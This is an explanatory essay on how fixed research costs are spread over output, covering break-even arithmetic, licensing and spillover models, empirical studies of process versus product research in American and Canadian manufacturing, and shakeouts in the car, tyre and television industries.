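# Economies of scale in research that makes production cheaper, from factories to AI

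## How a fixed research cost is spread over output

Economies of scale are the cost advantages a producer gets from being large. The familiar ones come from equipment. For example, a big tanker costs less per tonne of cargo than a small one. Research that makes production cheaper is another source. A firm pays once to find a better way to make something and can then use it on everything it makes, so the same discovery is worth more to a firm with a larger output. Economists developed this argument mainly for manufacturing, but it also applies to anyone who runs an expensive operation, including the companies that now spend billions of dollars on computing for AI.

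A process innovation, such as a cheaper way of welding car bodies, lowers the cost of making or running something, whereas a product innovation, such as an electric car, gives customers something new or better. Developing the welding method is a fixed cost, because the engineers' bill is the same whether the factory builds a thousand cars or a million. The steel in each car is part of the marginal cost, which is the cost of producing one more unit. Cost spreading means dividing the fixed cost of a technique over all the output the firm uses it on. *Big firms have different incentives*, a review of innovation research by Clancy and Dyèvre, gives the example of a process that takes $1 off the cost of each car. The process is worth $10,000 to a firm that expects to sell ten thousand cars and $1 million to a firm that expects to sell a million.

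A technique can be applied to any amount of output because it is a set of instructions, and following instructions does not use them up. Economists call this property nonrivalry, meaning that one factory's use of a method leaves just as much of it for the next factory. A skilled welder is rival, since she can only work in one place at a time. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, treated nonrivalry as the defining property of technology. In his example, a firm's engineers spend 10,000 hours designing a computer disk drive, and a $10 million factory with 100 workers then makes 100,000 drives a year. To double its output, the firm must build a second factory and hire another 100 workers, but it does not have to design the drive again. Spread over a year's output, the design time is six minutes per drive with one factory and three minutes with two.

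The idea grew out of an older argument about whether progress needs big business. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), Schumpeter called the large firm the "most powerful engine" of economic progress. He thought that monopolists often had better methods, partly because able managers controlled more of the industry and partly because they had stronger finances, though he added that mere size was "neither necessary nor sufficient". John Kenneth Galbraith was blunter in 1952. In a passage quoted in *Does radical innovation best get done by big firms or little ones?*, he praised an industry of a few large firms as well equipped to finance technical development and put it to use. Neither man based his argument on cost spreading. Arrow supplied the reasoning about information in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), where he noted that the use of knowledge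 about production "need not depend on the rate of production". He nevertheless concluded that monopoly weakens the incentive to invent. By the time Cohen, Levin and Mowery reviewed the debate in *Firm Size and R&D Intensity* (1987), spreading fixed costs over sales was one of four arguments for large size, along with easier finance, economies of scale in research itself, and help from departments such as marketing.

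### The break-even rule

A technique's cost base is the yearly spending it applies to. This can be far less than the firm's total spending. A better way of dyeing cloth, for example, saves nothing on weaving. Cohen and colleagues point out that the fixed-cost argument concerns the volume of a particular product line. A conglomerate of twenty small businesses may be a small producer in each of them.

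Suppose that a technique costs F to develop and saves a fraction s of a cost base S. In a year it saves sS, so it pays for itself within the year when

sS > F.

Dividing both sides by s gives the break-even scale, F/s, the smallest cost base at which the technique saves as much as it cost to develop. Halving the development cost or doubling the saving halves the break-even scale.

Suppose a technique costs $1 million to develop and cuts production costs by 1 per cent. Its break-even scale is $1 million divided by 0.01, or $100 million of production costs a year. Three firms make the same product at $100 a unit, and each must decide whether to develop the technique for its own use.

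| Yearly cost base | Units made | Yearly saving | Saving minus $1 million | Develops it? | Resulting unit cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 500,000 | $0.5 million | –$0.5 million | No | $100.00 |
| $500 million | 5 million | $5 million | $4 million | Yes | $99.20 |
| $5 billion | 50 million | $50 million | $49 million | Yes | $99.02 |

The last column adds each firm's share of the development cost to the new production cost of $99. That share is 20 cents a unit for the $500 million firm and 2 cents for the $5 billion firm. The smallest firm's unit cost is 98 cents higher than the largest firm's, while the middle firm's is only 18 cents higher, even though it is a tenth of the largest firm's size. Most of the gap therefore opens at the break-even point. Once a firm is well past that point, the fixed cost per unit is small, and further growth reduces it only slightly.

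The rule also gives the smallest saving that justifies a given research budget. For a $1 million project, that saving is F/S, which is 2 per cent for the $50 million firm, 0.2 per cent for the $500 million firm and 0.02 per cent for the $5 billion firm. The largest firm can therefore pursue small improvements that would waste money at the other two, and this matters more for its lead over the middle firm than the 18 cents do.

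If a technique stays in use for n years, the break-even scale falls to F/(sn), ignoring interest. A technique that lasted three years would save the smallest firm $1.5 million, more than the $1 million cost of the research, so the firm would do the research. Large producers therefore have a greater advantage when techniques are short-lived.

### What licensing does to the gap

If an outside developer with no factory pays the $1 million instead, it can license the technique to all three firms for a royalty on each unit. Together the firms make 55.5 million units, so a royalty of about 1.8 cents recovers the whole cost. Every firm then produces at roughly $99.02 a unit, which removes the cost gap between them. The developer would surely charge more, but Arrow showed that no firm will pay a royalty greater than the saving, here $1 a unit, because it can go back to the old method. With a $1 royalty,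 the developer collects $55.5 million a year and all three firms' costs return to $100 a unit. The royalty determines how the developer and the firms divide the saving, but as long as every firm pays the same amount per unit, larger firms have no cost advantage.

Other terms close less of the gap. If each firm pays an equal third of the $1 million as a flat fee, the smallest firm's cost per unit is $99.67 and the largest firm's is $99.01. The 66-cent gap remains because a flat fee is itself a fixed cost, which the largest firm spreads over more units. If the largest firm is the developer and charges its rivals 50 cents a unit, their cost per unit is $99.50 and its own is $99.02, not counting its royalty income.

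Arrow used this kind of reasoning to compare a monopolist with an inventor who licenses to a competitive industry. Suppose an invention lowers the unit cost from c to c′. If the saving is modest, the inventor can collect c – c′ on every unit the competitive industry sells. The monopolist gets the saving only on its own output, which is smaller because it holds back production to keep the price up. For a very small saving, the ratio of the inventor's incentive to the monopolist's equals the ratio of competitive to monopoly output. With constant unit costs and a straight-line demand curve, that ratio is two, so the inventor has twice the incentive to do the research. Arrow shared the premise of cost spreading, that a saving is worth more the more units it applies to. He reached the opposite conclusion about monopoly because an inventor who can enforce royalties earns them on the whole industry's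 output. He made a large simplification in this comparison by setting aside the difficulty of controlling an idea once other people have it.

### Research productivity, learning by doing and plant size

Cost spreading gives large firms an advantage even when their laboratories are no better at research. Research productivity is the improvement obtained per dollar of research, regardless of how much output the improvement applies to. In the example above, it is the same for all three firms, since $1 million buys each a 1 per cent improvement. The large firm still gains the most because it applies that improvement to more output.

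Large firms do not appear to be especially productive at research. Clancy's *The Size of Firms and the Nature of Innovation* reports that small firms get more patents per research dollar, even though they are less likely to patent what they invent. *The National Economic Council Gets It Wrong* (2023), published by ITIF, a think tank that defends large companies against antitrust campaigners, cites a study that points the other way. In it, the business professors Anne Marie Knott and Carl Vieregger estimated that a 10 per cent rise in revenue raises research productivity by 0.14 per cent. Even if that relationship held over a very wide range, a firm ten times larger would be only about 3 per cent more productive in research, while the same percentage saving in production costs would be worth ten times as much to it.

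Cost spreading can make a large firm's research look unproductive. Suppose every firm can choose from three projects that cost $1 million each and cut production costs by 3 per cent, 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent. Under the one-year rule, the $50 million firm does only the best project and gets 3 per cent for its $1 million. The $500 million firm does the best two and averages 2 per cent per million. The $5 billion firm does all three and averages less than 1.4 per cent per million, so it has the lowest research productivity of the three but also the lowest production costs. Cohen and Klepper (1996), in *A reprise of size and R and D*, made this point with a formal model of cost spreading, in reply to economists who had taken falling research productivity as proof that size brings no advantage. Part of the fall may also come from how research output is measured. Clancy and Dyèvre note that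 process innovations never appear in counts of new products and probably appear less often in patent counts, so a firm that concentrates on them will seem to get little for its money.

Learning by doing is another way that size can lower costs. Workers and managers find better methods as they work, without a research budget, and costs fall as the firm's accumulated output grows. In the growth models that Romer criticised, this knowledge is an unintended side effect of production. With cost spreading, someone chooses to pay for the technique, and future output determines whether it was worth the money. A small factory that has run for twenty years may have gained far more from learning than a huge new one, yet produce too little to justify a research project.

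Economies of scale in a plant come from using larger equipment. A common engineering rule of thumb is that the cost of equipment rises with the 0.6 power of its capacity, so doubling the capacity raises the cost by only about 52 per cent. A firm with ten small plants misses that saving, but it can still develop one technique and use it in all ten, which spreads the research cost over their combined output.

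### When cost spreading favours concentration

A cost advantage for large producers increases concentration, the share of an industry's output produced by its few largest organisations, only if three other conditions also hold.

- The technique cannot easily be sold or copied. Selling one is awkward, as Arrow explained: a buyer cannot judge what information is worth until he has seen it, and once he has seen it he has no need to pay. Patents help less with processes than with products. In a 1994 survey of 1,500 manufacturing laboratories that Clancy and Dyèvre describe, 23 per cent of respondents considered patents effective for protecting processes, against 35 per cent for products. Copying pulls the other way. Using a method tends to reveal it, and employees carry it to their next job. Economists call the benefit that others get without paying a spillover, and the developer's ability to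 prevent it appropriability. If the $5 billion firm paid for the technique and both rivals copied it free of charge, they would produce at $99.00 and it would produce at $99.02. It would still have been right to go ahead, with a net gain of $49 million, but its size would have won it no lead.

- Firms cannot quickly grow to exploit it. If the $50 million firm could double its sales within months, it would reach the break-even scale, and its starting size would hardly matter. Cohen and Klepper (1996), in *Firm size and the nature of innovation within industries*, proposed that process innovations bring less growth than product innovations do and are harder to sell as bare knowledge. The return on process research then depends heavily on how much the firm already makes when it does the research.

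- Further savings remain to be found. A single 1 per cent advantage is small, and rivals will learn the method sooner or later. A steady supply of such techniques is another matter. Suppose that a new one turns up every year for ten years, each costing $1 million and saving 1 per cent, that none of them leaks, and that the firms' outputs stay the same. By the tenth year the $5 billion firm produces at about $90.46 a unit. The $50 million firm, for which no single project ever pays under the one-year rule, is still at $100, a handicap that could drive it out of the business.

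The $500 million firm, which can afford all ten techniques, produces at about $90.64 in the tenth year, only 18 cents more than a competitor ten times its size. On these numbers, cost spreading removes producers below the break-even scale but gives the largest producers little advantage over others above it. The largest firm would gain a substantial cost advantage over the middle one only if many of the available improvements were too small or too expensive for anyone else to pursue.

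## Process research in American manufacturing

The three firms in the last example could only accept or reject techniques at a fixed price. A real firm also chooses how much research to do. Within a given American industry, large firms spend more on research than small firms, roughly in proportion to their sales. This is puzzling because they also get fewer innovations for each dollar they spend.

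Both findings date back to at least the 1980s. Clancy describes a 1982 study of 2,600 manufacturing firms by Bound, Griliches and colleagues, in which research spending rose in proportion to sales, but firms with larger research programmes got fewer patents per dollar. In 1987 Acs and Audretsch found a similar pattern without relying on patents. They used a government list of new products, processes and services drawn from 100 trade journals, and large firms had fewer of these per employee, though some industries showed the opposite.

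In 1996, Cohen and Klepper set out to answer the view that size brings no advantage in research. Their model of cost spreading accounts for both findings behind that view. The first is that ten firms with sales of $1 billion each spend as much on research in total as one firm with sales of $10 billion. The second is that the smaller firms get more inventions for the money.

### How much research is worth doing

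Suppose that a firm makes q units a year and spends r on process research. The research lowers the cost of each unit by s(r), so the firm's gain is

q · s(r) – r.

More research brings a larger saving, but with diminishing returns, because a sensible firm tries its best ideas first. The logarithm, s(r) = a·ln(r), is a convenient curve with this shape, where a measures how fruitful research is in the industry. Each doubling of the research budget r then adds the same amount to the saving s.

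The firm should keep spending until the last dollar of research saves exactly one dollar of production cost. An extra dollar lowers the cost of a unit by a/r. It does so on q units, so it is worth aq/r in all. Setting this equal to 1 gives

r = aq.

The best research budget is proportional to output if returns to research diminish at a particular rate. Cohen and Klepper's model also allows other rates. If returns diminish faster, the budget rises less than in proportion to output, but a larger firm still spends more than a smaller one.

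Take two firms that make the same product, which costs $100 a unit before any research, and let a be 10 cents.

| | Small firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|
| Units a year | 1 million | 100 million |
| Research spending | $100,000 | $10 million |
| Research spending per unit | 10 cents | 10 cents |
| Saving per unit | $1.15 | $1.61 |
| Unit cost, including research | $98.95 | $98.49 |
| Unit-cost saving per $100,000 of research | $1.15 | 1.6 cents |
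| Total money saved per research dollar | $11.51 | $16.12 |

The large firm spends a hundred times as much on research as the small one, but its saving per unit is only 40 per cent bigger. Its laboratory therefore looks about 70 times less productive when measured by the reduction in unit cost per research dollar. But each of its units costs 46 cents less to make, and its research pays better than the small firm's because the saving applies to so many units. As in the earlier example of three projects, its average productivity is low because it works further down the list of ideas.

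If the large firm were split into a hundred small ones, each making the same discoveries and keeping them to itself, total research spending would stay at $10 million, but the yearly cost of producing the same output would rise by $46 million. Large and small firms can therefore spend the same amount on research per dollar of sales and still have different production costs.

The assumption that all hundred firms make the same discoveries favours the large firm. Cohen and Klepper (1992), in *The tradeoff between firm size and diversity*, argued that an industry of many small firms will try more approaches, while an industry of large firms will push each approach further. They called their case a set of "reasonable but unsubstantiated assumptions and arguments" and did not establish which effect is larger.

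### Why large firms should favour processes

Proportional spending is weak evidence for this model, because firms that set their research budgets at, say, 3 per cent of sales out of habit would produce the same pattern. Cohen and Klepper's other 1996 paper, *Firm size and the nature of innovation within industries*, provides a stronger test by examining how firms divide their research between processes and products.

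The prediction rests on the two assumptions mentioned earlier, that process innovations are harder than product innovations to sell to other firms as knowledge, and that they bring less growth. A carmaker with a cheaper welding method can cut its prices slightly and win some customers, but it will mostly use the method on cars it would have made anyway. A new type of car, however, can attract people who have never bought from the firm, and other manufacturers may pay to license the design. Part of the return on product research therefore does not depend on how large the firm already is.

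Koo and Cozzarin (2021), in *Do Large Firms Pursue More Process Innovation*, restate the model with two further quantities: h, the fraction of existing buyers who take up the firm's new product, and K, the extra output that comes from new buyers and licensees. With logarithmic returns, the best budget for process research is fq and the best budget for product research is g(hq + K), where f and g measure how fruitful each sort of research is. The share of research that goes to processes is then

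p = fq / [fq + g(hq + K)].

Let f and g both be 10 cents, let half of existing buyers take the new product, and let K be 5 million units.

| Units a year | Process research | Product research | Process share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $0.1 million | $0.55 million | 15% |
| 10 million | $1 million | $1 million | 50% |
| 100 million | $10 million | $5.5 million | 65% |

The share rises with size, quickly at first and then more slowly, towards a ceiling of two-thirds. If K were zero, it would be two-thirds for every firm. The whole effect comes from new customers and licensees, who matter a great deal to a small firm's product research but hardly at all to a very large firm's. By the same arithmetic, total research per unit falls with size, from 65 cents for the smallest firm to 20 cents for the middle one and 15.5 cents for the largest. Research spending should therefore be close to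 proportional to size only among fairly large firms, and Clancy reports that pattern for firms above a certain size.

### What the American data showed

To test any of this, economists needed to know how much a firm sold in each industry, not just its total sales. Scott (2013) recounts in *The U.S. Federal Trade Commission's Line of Business Program and Innovation Research* how the commission gathered these figures for a few years in the 1970s. It made more than 400 of the largest American manufacturers report sales, costs and research separately for every industry they worked in. The average firm was active in about eight manufacturing industries. Cohen, who used the figures for much of his career, told Scott that they were "the best R&D data ever". Scores of companies sued to stop the programme, and the commission collected no data for the years after 1977.

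Cohen and colleagues used them in 1987 to study 2,494 business units, each consisting of one firm's operations in one industry. They compared each unit's research intensity, which is its research spending as a percentage of its sales, with its own size and its parent firm's size. Among units that did research, the unit's own size made no difference to intensity. The parent's size seemed to have a slight effect: a firm would have to grow by $17 billion to raise intensity by one percentage point. This effect was no longer statistically significant once they removed seven outliers out of 1,797 and allowed for differences between industries. The two size measures together explained less than one per cent of the variation in intensity, while industry explained nearly half.

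Cohen and colleagues wrote that they found "little support for Schumpeter", but Cohen and Klepper's model is consistent with what they found. If r = aq, research per unit of output is a, which depends on the industry and not on the size of the firm, so intensity should vary by industry but not by size. The 1987 study also found that larger business units were more likely to do any research, which fits the break-even rule. These results do not rule out the possibility that firms simply budget a fixed percentage of sales for research, which would also make intensity the same at every size.

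Cohen and Klepper used data from the economist F. M. Scherer, who had gone through more than 15,000 patents and assigned each one to the industry that produced the invention and the industry that would use it. An invention counted as a process if the two industries were the same. Cohen and Klepper calculated the process share of each business unit's patents, which averaged 27.9 per cent, and tested industry by industry whether it rose with the unit's sales. They used a Tobit regression, which suits shares that cluster at zero and one.

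The share tended to rise with size, but only weakly. According to Koo and Cozzarin, the relation was statistically significant in only 4 of 36 industries, and the predicted flattening at large sizes was significant in one. At the usual 5 per cent level, chance alone would be expected to produce about two significant results in 36 tests. A weak tendency can still be real if no single industry has enough firms to reveal it, so the result is weak evidence that the share rises with size.

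Patents were also a poor measure of process research. Firms keep many process innovations secret, which Cohen and Klepper argued would not bias their results if the tendency to patent is unrelated to firm size within an industry. That condition looks doubtful, because Clancy cites a survey of more than 40,000 American firms, run between 2008 and 2015, in which 69 per cent of those with sales above $1 billion called patents important, against 24 per cent of those with sales below $10 million. Patents would understate the process share of large firms' research if this difference comes mainly from how they treat products, and overstate it if it comes mainly from how they treat processes.

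Two later American studies, both described by Clancy and Dyèvre, support the 1996 result. Akcigit and Kerr used a government survey of research from 1979 to 1989 and found that firms with more employees devoted a larger share of their research to processes. Liu, Sojli and Tham classified patents from 1976 to 2020 as process or product patents by the words in their titles and claims, and found that public companies with more process than product patents tended to be larger. The survey is better evidence than the patents because it measures what firms spent.

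### The Canadian test

Koo and Cozzarin had better data than Cohen and Klepper. Statistics Canada's innovation surveys of 2009 and 2012 asked manufacturers directly how many process and product innovations they had made and how much they had spent on each type. The law required firms to reply, and the sample included businesses with fewer than 20 employees, whether or not they held patents. The surveys gave 5,077 observations and two measures of the process share, which averaged 34.6 per cent by number of innovations and 42.5 per cent by spending.

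Counted by number, the process share rose slightly with sales across manufacturing as a whole. Koo and Cozzarin's straight-line estimate implies that an extra $1 billion of sales raises the share by about two percentage points, in a sample where the average firm sold $32.6 million. Only two of the 18 industry groups had a significant relation, positive in food and negative in paper. When the relation was allowed to flatten at large sizes, four groups showed a significant rise, including machinery and transport equipment.

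The prediction failed when research was measured by spending. Across manufacturing as a whole, firm size had no significant relation to the share of research spending that went to processes. Five industry groups had a significant straight-line relation, and in four of them the share was lower in larger firms. This result is more damaging to the model than the other one, because the model is about how firms divide their research budgets, and Cohen and Klepper had said that spending would be the better measure if they could get the data.

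One possible explanation is that the Canadian surveys treat a whole enterprise as a single firm, so they cannot distinguish a producer with one large product line from one with many small lines. Koo and Cozzarin suggest that firms may have had fewer product lines when Cohen and Klepper did their work, which would have made costs easier to spread. But average sales in the sample were $32.6 million, so most of the firms are very unlikely to have been large conglomerates.

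A more serious problem is that the two measures can give very different estimates of how much firms focus on processes. In Canadian food, drink and tobacco, processes made up 21 per cent of innovations and 56 per cent of research spending. In transport equipment, they made up 61 per cent of innovations and 35 per cent of spending. *Measuring Process Innovation Output* (Rammer 2022) reports that German firms devoted 27 per cent of their 2014 innovation budgets to processes and 53 per cent to products, and could not assign the remaining 20 per cent to either. When the German survey began asking about cost savings, relatively few of the firms with new processes reported any. Many new processes improve quality instead, as online banking did for bank customers, so a survey of process innovation covers much more than the cost-cutting in the model.

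Other tests abroad have not settled the matter. Fritsch and Meschede (2001), in *Product innovation, process innovation, and size*, found that German firms' process research rose only slightly faster with size than their product research did, and that both rose less than in proportion to size. Koo and Cozzarin note that Inkmann later got the opposite result from the same data after correcting for how firms entered the sample. Large American firms probably do lean slightly towards process research, but this pattern does not show up reliably in other countries.

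A strong lean towards process research would also not prove that cost spreading was the cause. Clancy and Dyèvre point to another incentive, the replacement effect, which goes back to Arrow. A firm that already sells a successful product has less to gain from inventing a better one, because the new product would take sales from the old. Large firms are usually the ones with successful products to protect, so they would shift away from product research even without cost spreading. There is some evidence for this in the drug industry, where Cunningham, Ederer and Ma found that companies were more likely to drop an acquired drug project if it overlapped with a drug they already had. Both incentives would raise the process share of research in large firms, but only cost spreading would lead those firms to do more process research in absolute terms because they have more output to use it on.

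### Reverse causation

Size may also be a result of research. A firm that finds cheaper methods can cut its prices, win customers and grow. A survey would then find big research budgets in big firms even if output had no influence on the budget. Cohen and colleagues tried to address this by measuring sales a year earlier than research, and Koo and Cozzarin used average sales over the three previous years. These lags do not solve the problem, because a firm that was good at research in 1976 was probably good at it in 1973 as well. Koo and Cozzarin acknowledge this but left it uncorrected so that their test would match the original.

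Ceccagnoli (2005), in *Firm Heterogeneity, Imitation, and the Incentives for Cost Reducing R&D Effort*, modeled research and firm size as influencing each other. In the model, research lowers a firm's costs, lower costs raise its output, and higher output makes research more worthwhile. Using a 1994 survey of American industrial laboratories, Ceccagnoli concluded that research and size determine each other and that research is proportional to size.

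Because size and research each affect the other, the correlation between them doesn't measure how much more research a firm would do if its output doubled for some unrelated reason. But the rule r = aq holds however the firm reached its output. A manufacturer that grew large through good research can still use next year's technique on more units than its small rivals can. If anything, the feedback makes concentration more likely, and Klepper included it in a model of how firms enter and leave an industry.

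### Licensing and copying

Licensing is a more direct threat, because it removes one of the two assumptions. If the firms that make 1 million and 100 million units can each also collect the full saving on 50 million units made by licensees, the best research budget becomes a(q + 50 million), which is $5.1 million for the small firm and $15 million for the large one. The large firm now spends about three times as much as the small one, instead of a hundred times as much, and the gap in their production costs falls from 46 cents a unit to 11. Cohen and Klepper accepted the point in 1992, noting that research should rise less than in proportion to size if firms can sell some of their innovations or can grow quickly whatever their present size.

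Even with some licensing, the process share should still rise with firm size. In the earlier example with three firms, this holds as long as each firm's process research earns a return on fewer than 10 million units made by other firms. At 10 million, the share is the same for every firm, and above that it is higher for smaller firms.

Copying without payment is another matter, since the developer earns nothing from it. The natural expectation is that copying discourages research, and in a model published by Michael Spence in 1984 it does. Spence assumed that a rival's research is a perfect substitute for a firm's own. Levin and Reiss (1989), in *Cost-Reducing and Demand-Creating R&D with Spillovers*, dropped that assumption and separated two properties of spillovers that are easy to confuse. The extent of spillovers, w, is how much of a rival's research a firm can use. The productivity of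 spillovers, γ, is the percentage fall in unit cost when the industry's shared pool of knowledge grows by one per cent. A third number, α, gives the same percentage for the knowledge that a firm gets only from its own research. In an industry of N identical firms, the model gives

process research ÷ variable production cost = α + γ / [1 + w(N – 1)].

Suppose that there are five firms, α is 0.02 and γ is 0.03. Each firm spends 5 per cent of its production cost on research if nothing leaks, 3 per cent if half of every rival's research is usable, and 2.6 per cent if all of it is. This decline agrees with Spence. But if half still leaks and γ doubles, so that shared knowledge is twice as useful, spending rises from 3 to 4 per cent. Each firm's own research also adds to the shared pool, and a firm gains more from adding to the pool when the pool does more to lower its costs, even though its rivals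 benefit too.

The number of firms is fixed in this example, but in the full model it changes as firms enter or leave. In the version with only process research, more extensive spillovers then lower concentration, and more productive spillovers raise it. Levin and Reiss estimated their model on American manufacturing and found that the extent and productivity of spillovers both vary a good deal between industries, which helps explain why some industries where knowledge leaks freely still spend heavily on research. Because all the firms in the model are identical, it cannot show whether copying helps small firms more than large ones.

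Ceccagnoli's model divides an industry into firms that do research and a fringe of firms that do none. In the model, the researching firms are also better at copying, which is plausible because earlier work by Cohen and Levinthal suggested that a firm needs research of its own to make use of other people's. Copying between the researching firms lowers costs for all of them, so they take sales from the fringe, and each can spread the cost of its research over more output. But copying also means that a firm's discoveries help its strongest competitors, so it wins less extra business by making them.

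The importance of the second effect depends on the size of the fringe. With two researching firms and no fringe, perfect copying between them halves the extra output that a firm gains from cutting its own costs. With eight fringe firms that cannot copy at all, the same copying reduces the gain by only a tenth, because most of the firm's competitors still use the old methods. Copying between the researching firms leads them to do more research if the fringe is large enough, research is cheap enough and demand rises enough when prices fall.

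Ceccagnoli had no measure of what research cost or how customers responded, so could not test that last result directly. The survey did support the part about the fringe. Among firms of the same size, those with relatively more rivals that did no research put more effort into research themselves, and leaks discouraged them less. In an industry with such rivals, when knowledge leaks between firms that do research, those that do none fall further behind.

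## How cost-cutting research thinned out producers

A firm with lower costs than its rivals may keep the difference as profit. Its advantage concentrates the industry only if the firm expands and its extra output lowers the price enough to drive others out. Klepper (1996) modelled this process over time in *Entry, Exit, Growth, and Innovation over the Product Life Cycle*. He wanted to explain a pattern common in new industries, where many firms enter for some years, then entry largely stops and the number of producers falls steeply, often while sales are still growing. Economists call this fall a shakeout.

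### Klepper's model

In the model, a limited number of potential entrants consider joining the industry each year. They differ in how well they innovate, and those that join start small. Every firm then decides how much to spend on product research and on process research, and how much to expand. Faster expansion costs more, so no firm can become large at once. Rivals copy new methods after a year, so a firm has to keep renewing its cost advantage. This is easier for a large firm, because the savings from process research grow in proportion to output.

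The earlier example of two firms gives a rough idea of what happens next. With a at 10 cents, a firm making q units a year had a unit cost, including research, of

100 + a – a·ln(aq).

At a price of $99, both firms make money, but selling one more unit adds 15 cents to the profit of the firm making 1 million units and 61 cents to the profit of the firm making 100 million. The large firm will pay more to expand, so it adds more units each year. As total output grows, the price falls. The formula also gives the smallest output at which a firm can still cover its costs.

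| Price | Smallest viable output (units a year) |
|---|---|
| $99.50 | 4,000 |
| $99.00 | 600,000 |
| $98.80 | 4.4 million |
| $98.60 | 33 million |
| $98.50 | 89 million |

Every 10-cent fall in the price multiplies the smallest viable output by about 2.7. Suppose no newcomer can start with more than 600,000 units. Entry then stops when the price drops below $99. A firm that began just as small ten years earlier may have reached 20 million units, and it can survive at a price of $98.70. A firm that arrived last year has had no time to grow, so it leaves. In the full model, copying also lowers every firm's starting cost of $100 each year, and the price falls with it.

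A very capable latecomer can survive longer because better products bring it extra profit. Eventually the price falls too low for even the best latecomer to make a profit. Klepper's model predicts that the surviving firms put more and more effort into improving their production processes, while the number of firms and the variety of new products decline.

### Four American industries

Klepper and the economist Kenneth Simons tested these ideas on American makers of cars, tyres, televisions and penicillin, using lists of the firms in each industry from its earliest years. They chose these industries because their shakeouts were extreme. According to RPI's *Ken Simons*, a summary of Simons's research, the number of producers commonly falls by 30 to 80 per cent, but some industries have no shakeout. The four cases are therefore useful for studying how shakeouts work, but of little use for estimating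 how often they happen.

The counts below come from Klepper, in *Entry and Entrants in Innovative New Industries*, a set of lecture slides.

| Product | Producers at the peak | Producers later | Leading firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 272 | 9 | Ford, General Motors and Chrysler, with over 80% of the market in 1930 |
| Tyres | 278 | 43 | Goodyear, Uniroyal, Goodrich and Firestone, with over 70% in 1930 |
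| Televisions | 105 | 21 | RCA, Zenith and GE |

According to Simons, the number of tyre producers rose from about 10 in 1905 to a peak of 274 in 1922. Penicillin went through a similar boom and shakeout, with fewer firms.

None of these industries ended up with a single producer. This is the expected result of cost spreading, which gives the largest firm little advantage over other firms that are well past the break-even scale. Several large firms can therefore survive while hundreds of small ones disappear.

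In both tyres and televisions, about one in ten early entrants became industry leaders, compared with about one in a hundred firms that entered a few years later. Klepper counts 11 leaders among the 105 firms that began making tyres between 1901 and 1911, but only 5 among the 406 that entered between 1912 and 1925. Almost no firms entered after that. In televisions, 7 of the 72 firms that entered between 1946 and 1948 became leaders, compared with 1 of the 84 that entered between 1949 and 1957. Klepper and Simons (2000), in *The Making of an Oligopoly*, found that early entrants and larger firms in the tyre industry also survived longer.

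The leaders also produced nearly all the important innovations. Klepper lists 16 major innovations by tyre producers between 1895 and 1940, and firms outside the leading group contributed only a quarter share in one of them. For televisions he lists 24 between 1946 and 1979, and firms outside the group account for one and a half. Klepper's model predicts this pattern, but it would also appear if a few firms were better at innovation and became leaders for that reason. The model includes both effects, and counting innovations cannot separate them.

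Evidence from television partly avoids this problem, because many of the entrants had previously been in another business. Of the 265 radio producers that existed when the television industry began, those that were large, experienced and already making radios for the home were more likely to enter it, and they also survived longer. Simons reports that television makers with no background in radio left the industry first, then the smaller radio firms, while the big radio firms lasted longest. Success in televisions cannot have caused a firm's size in radio years earlier, so this is better evidence that size helps than a comparison of television makers by their current size. It does not prove that cost spreading was the reason, because a big radio firm also had engineers, dealers and a well-known name. Klepper (2002), in *Firm Survival and the Evolution of Oligopoly*, examined experience before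 entry and the timing of entry in all four industries.

The idea that an early lead lasts fits the car industry less neatly. Firms that started later overtook several early leaders, such as Locomobile. Klepper notes that many of the later leaders were spinoffs, founded by people who had worked for other carmakers. These founders brought knowledge with them, so their firms started with much of an established firm's skill. A late entrant could still survive as long as prices were high enough for a small producer to grow.

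Patents did little to keep the leaders ahead. Simons says that firms suspended their patent rights wholly in cars and partly in televisions and penicillin, yet all three industries progressed rapidly and still had shakeouts. Easy copying should weaken cost spreading, but Klepper's model suggests why it did not prevent concentration here. If copying takes a year and large firms find more improvements each year than small ones do, the small firms are always about a year behind in their methods but have to sell at the current price.

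Learning by doing could also favour early entrants, since they have practised for longer. Simons doubts that it explains the long fall in costs. Workers on a production line usually stop getting faster after weeks or months, but manufacturing costs fall for decades. He credits deliberate innovation, including small changes to production that never appear in a research budget. Those changes take someone's time and apply to everything the factory makes, so their cost can be spread across its output, as with a formal research project.

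Klepper did not think governments should try to prevent such shakeouts. Larger firms find more improvements worth making, and society benefits from the lower costs. But he also pointed out that American producers of cars, tyres and televisions declined after new firms stopped entering those industries, and suggested that a few incumbents with similar views may have ignored good ideas. He proposed making it easy for employees to leave and start competing firms.

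### A single invention or a dominant design

*The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry* (Jovanovic and MacDonald, 1994) proposes that one large invention can cause a shakeout without a continuing race in research. In the model, a new technology attracts many firms, and a later invention makes it efficient to produce on a much larger scale. Firms that master the later invention expand, the price falls, and firms that fail to adopt it leave.

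They estimated the model on American tyre makers and concluded that the invention behind the shakeout was the Banbury mixer of 1916, which mixes rubber with other ingredients. Car sales did not seem to explain the shakeout, and no other tyre invention seemed to have raised the best firm size enough to cause another. Large firms also win in this account, but because the new equipment suits high output. This economy of scale is in the plant and would operate even if the firms did no research of their own.

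Utterback and Suárez (1993) put the turning point at the arrival of a dominant design, the version of a product that most buyers come to expect. Before it arrives, firms compete by offering different kinds of car or typewriter, and a small firm with a good idea has a chance. Once the design has settled, competition moves to large-scale production, management and standardisation, which favour larger firms, and firms that cannot adapt go out of business. Klepper also predicts a shift from products to processes, but in his account it happens gradually as firms grow and does not require a settled design.

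Klepper and Simons compared the three theories in all four industries in *Technological Extinctions of Industrial Firms* (1997) and returned to the question in *Industry shakeouts and technological change* (2005). The theories differ partly in the pattern of exits they predict. If a single event makes many firms obsolete, the percentage leaving each year should jump, then settle once the survivors have adapted. In Klepper's model, the number of firms can fall without any such jump. Suppose an industry has 200 firms, and each year 10 per cent leave and 20 new ones replace them. If entry stops and the exit rate stays the same, about 70 firms remain after ten years and 24 after twenty.

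Simons reports that the four industries generally followed this second pattern. Exit rates were not systematically higher during the shakeouts, and the number of firms kept falling for decades because new ones had stopped entering. Tyres are an important exception, since Klepper and Simons found in 2000 that exits from the industry surged after 1922, which fits Jovanovic and MacDonald's theory better. But the surge came six years after the invention of the Banbury mixer, while other changes were under way, including the spread of the longer-lasting cord tyre. A large invention may have made the tyre shakeout more abrupt, but it is a poor general explanation for the other three.

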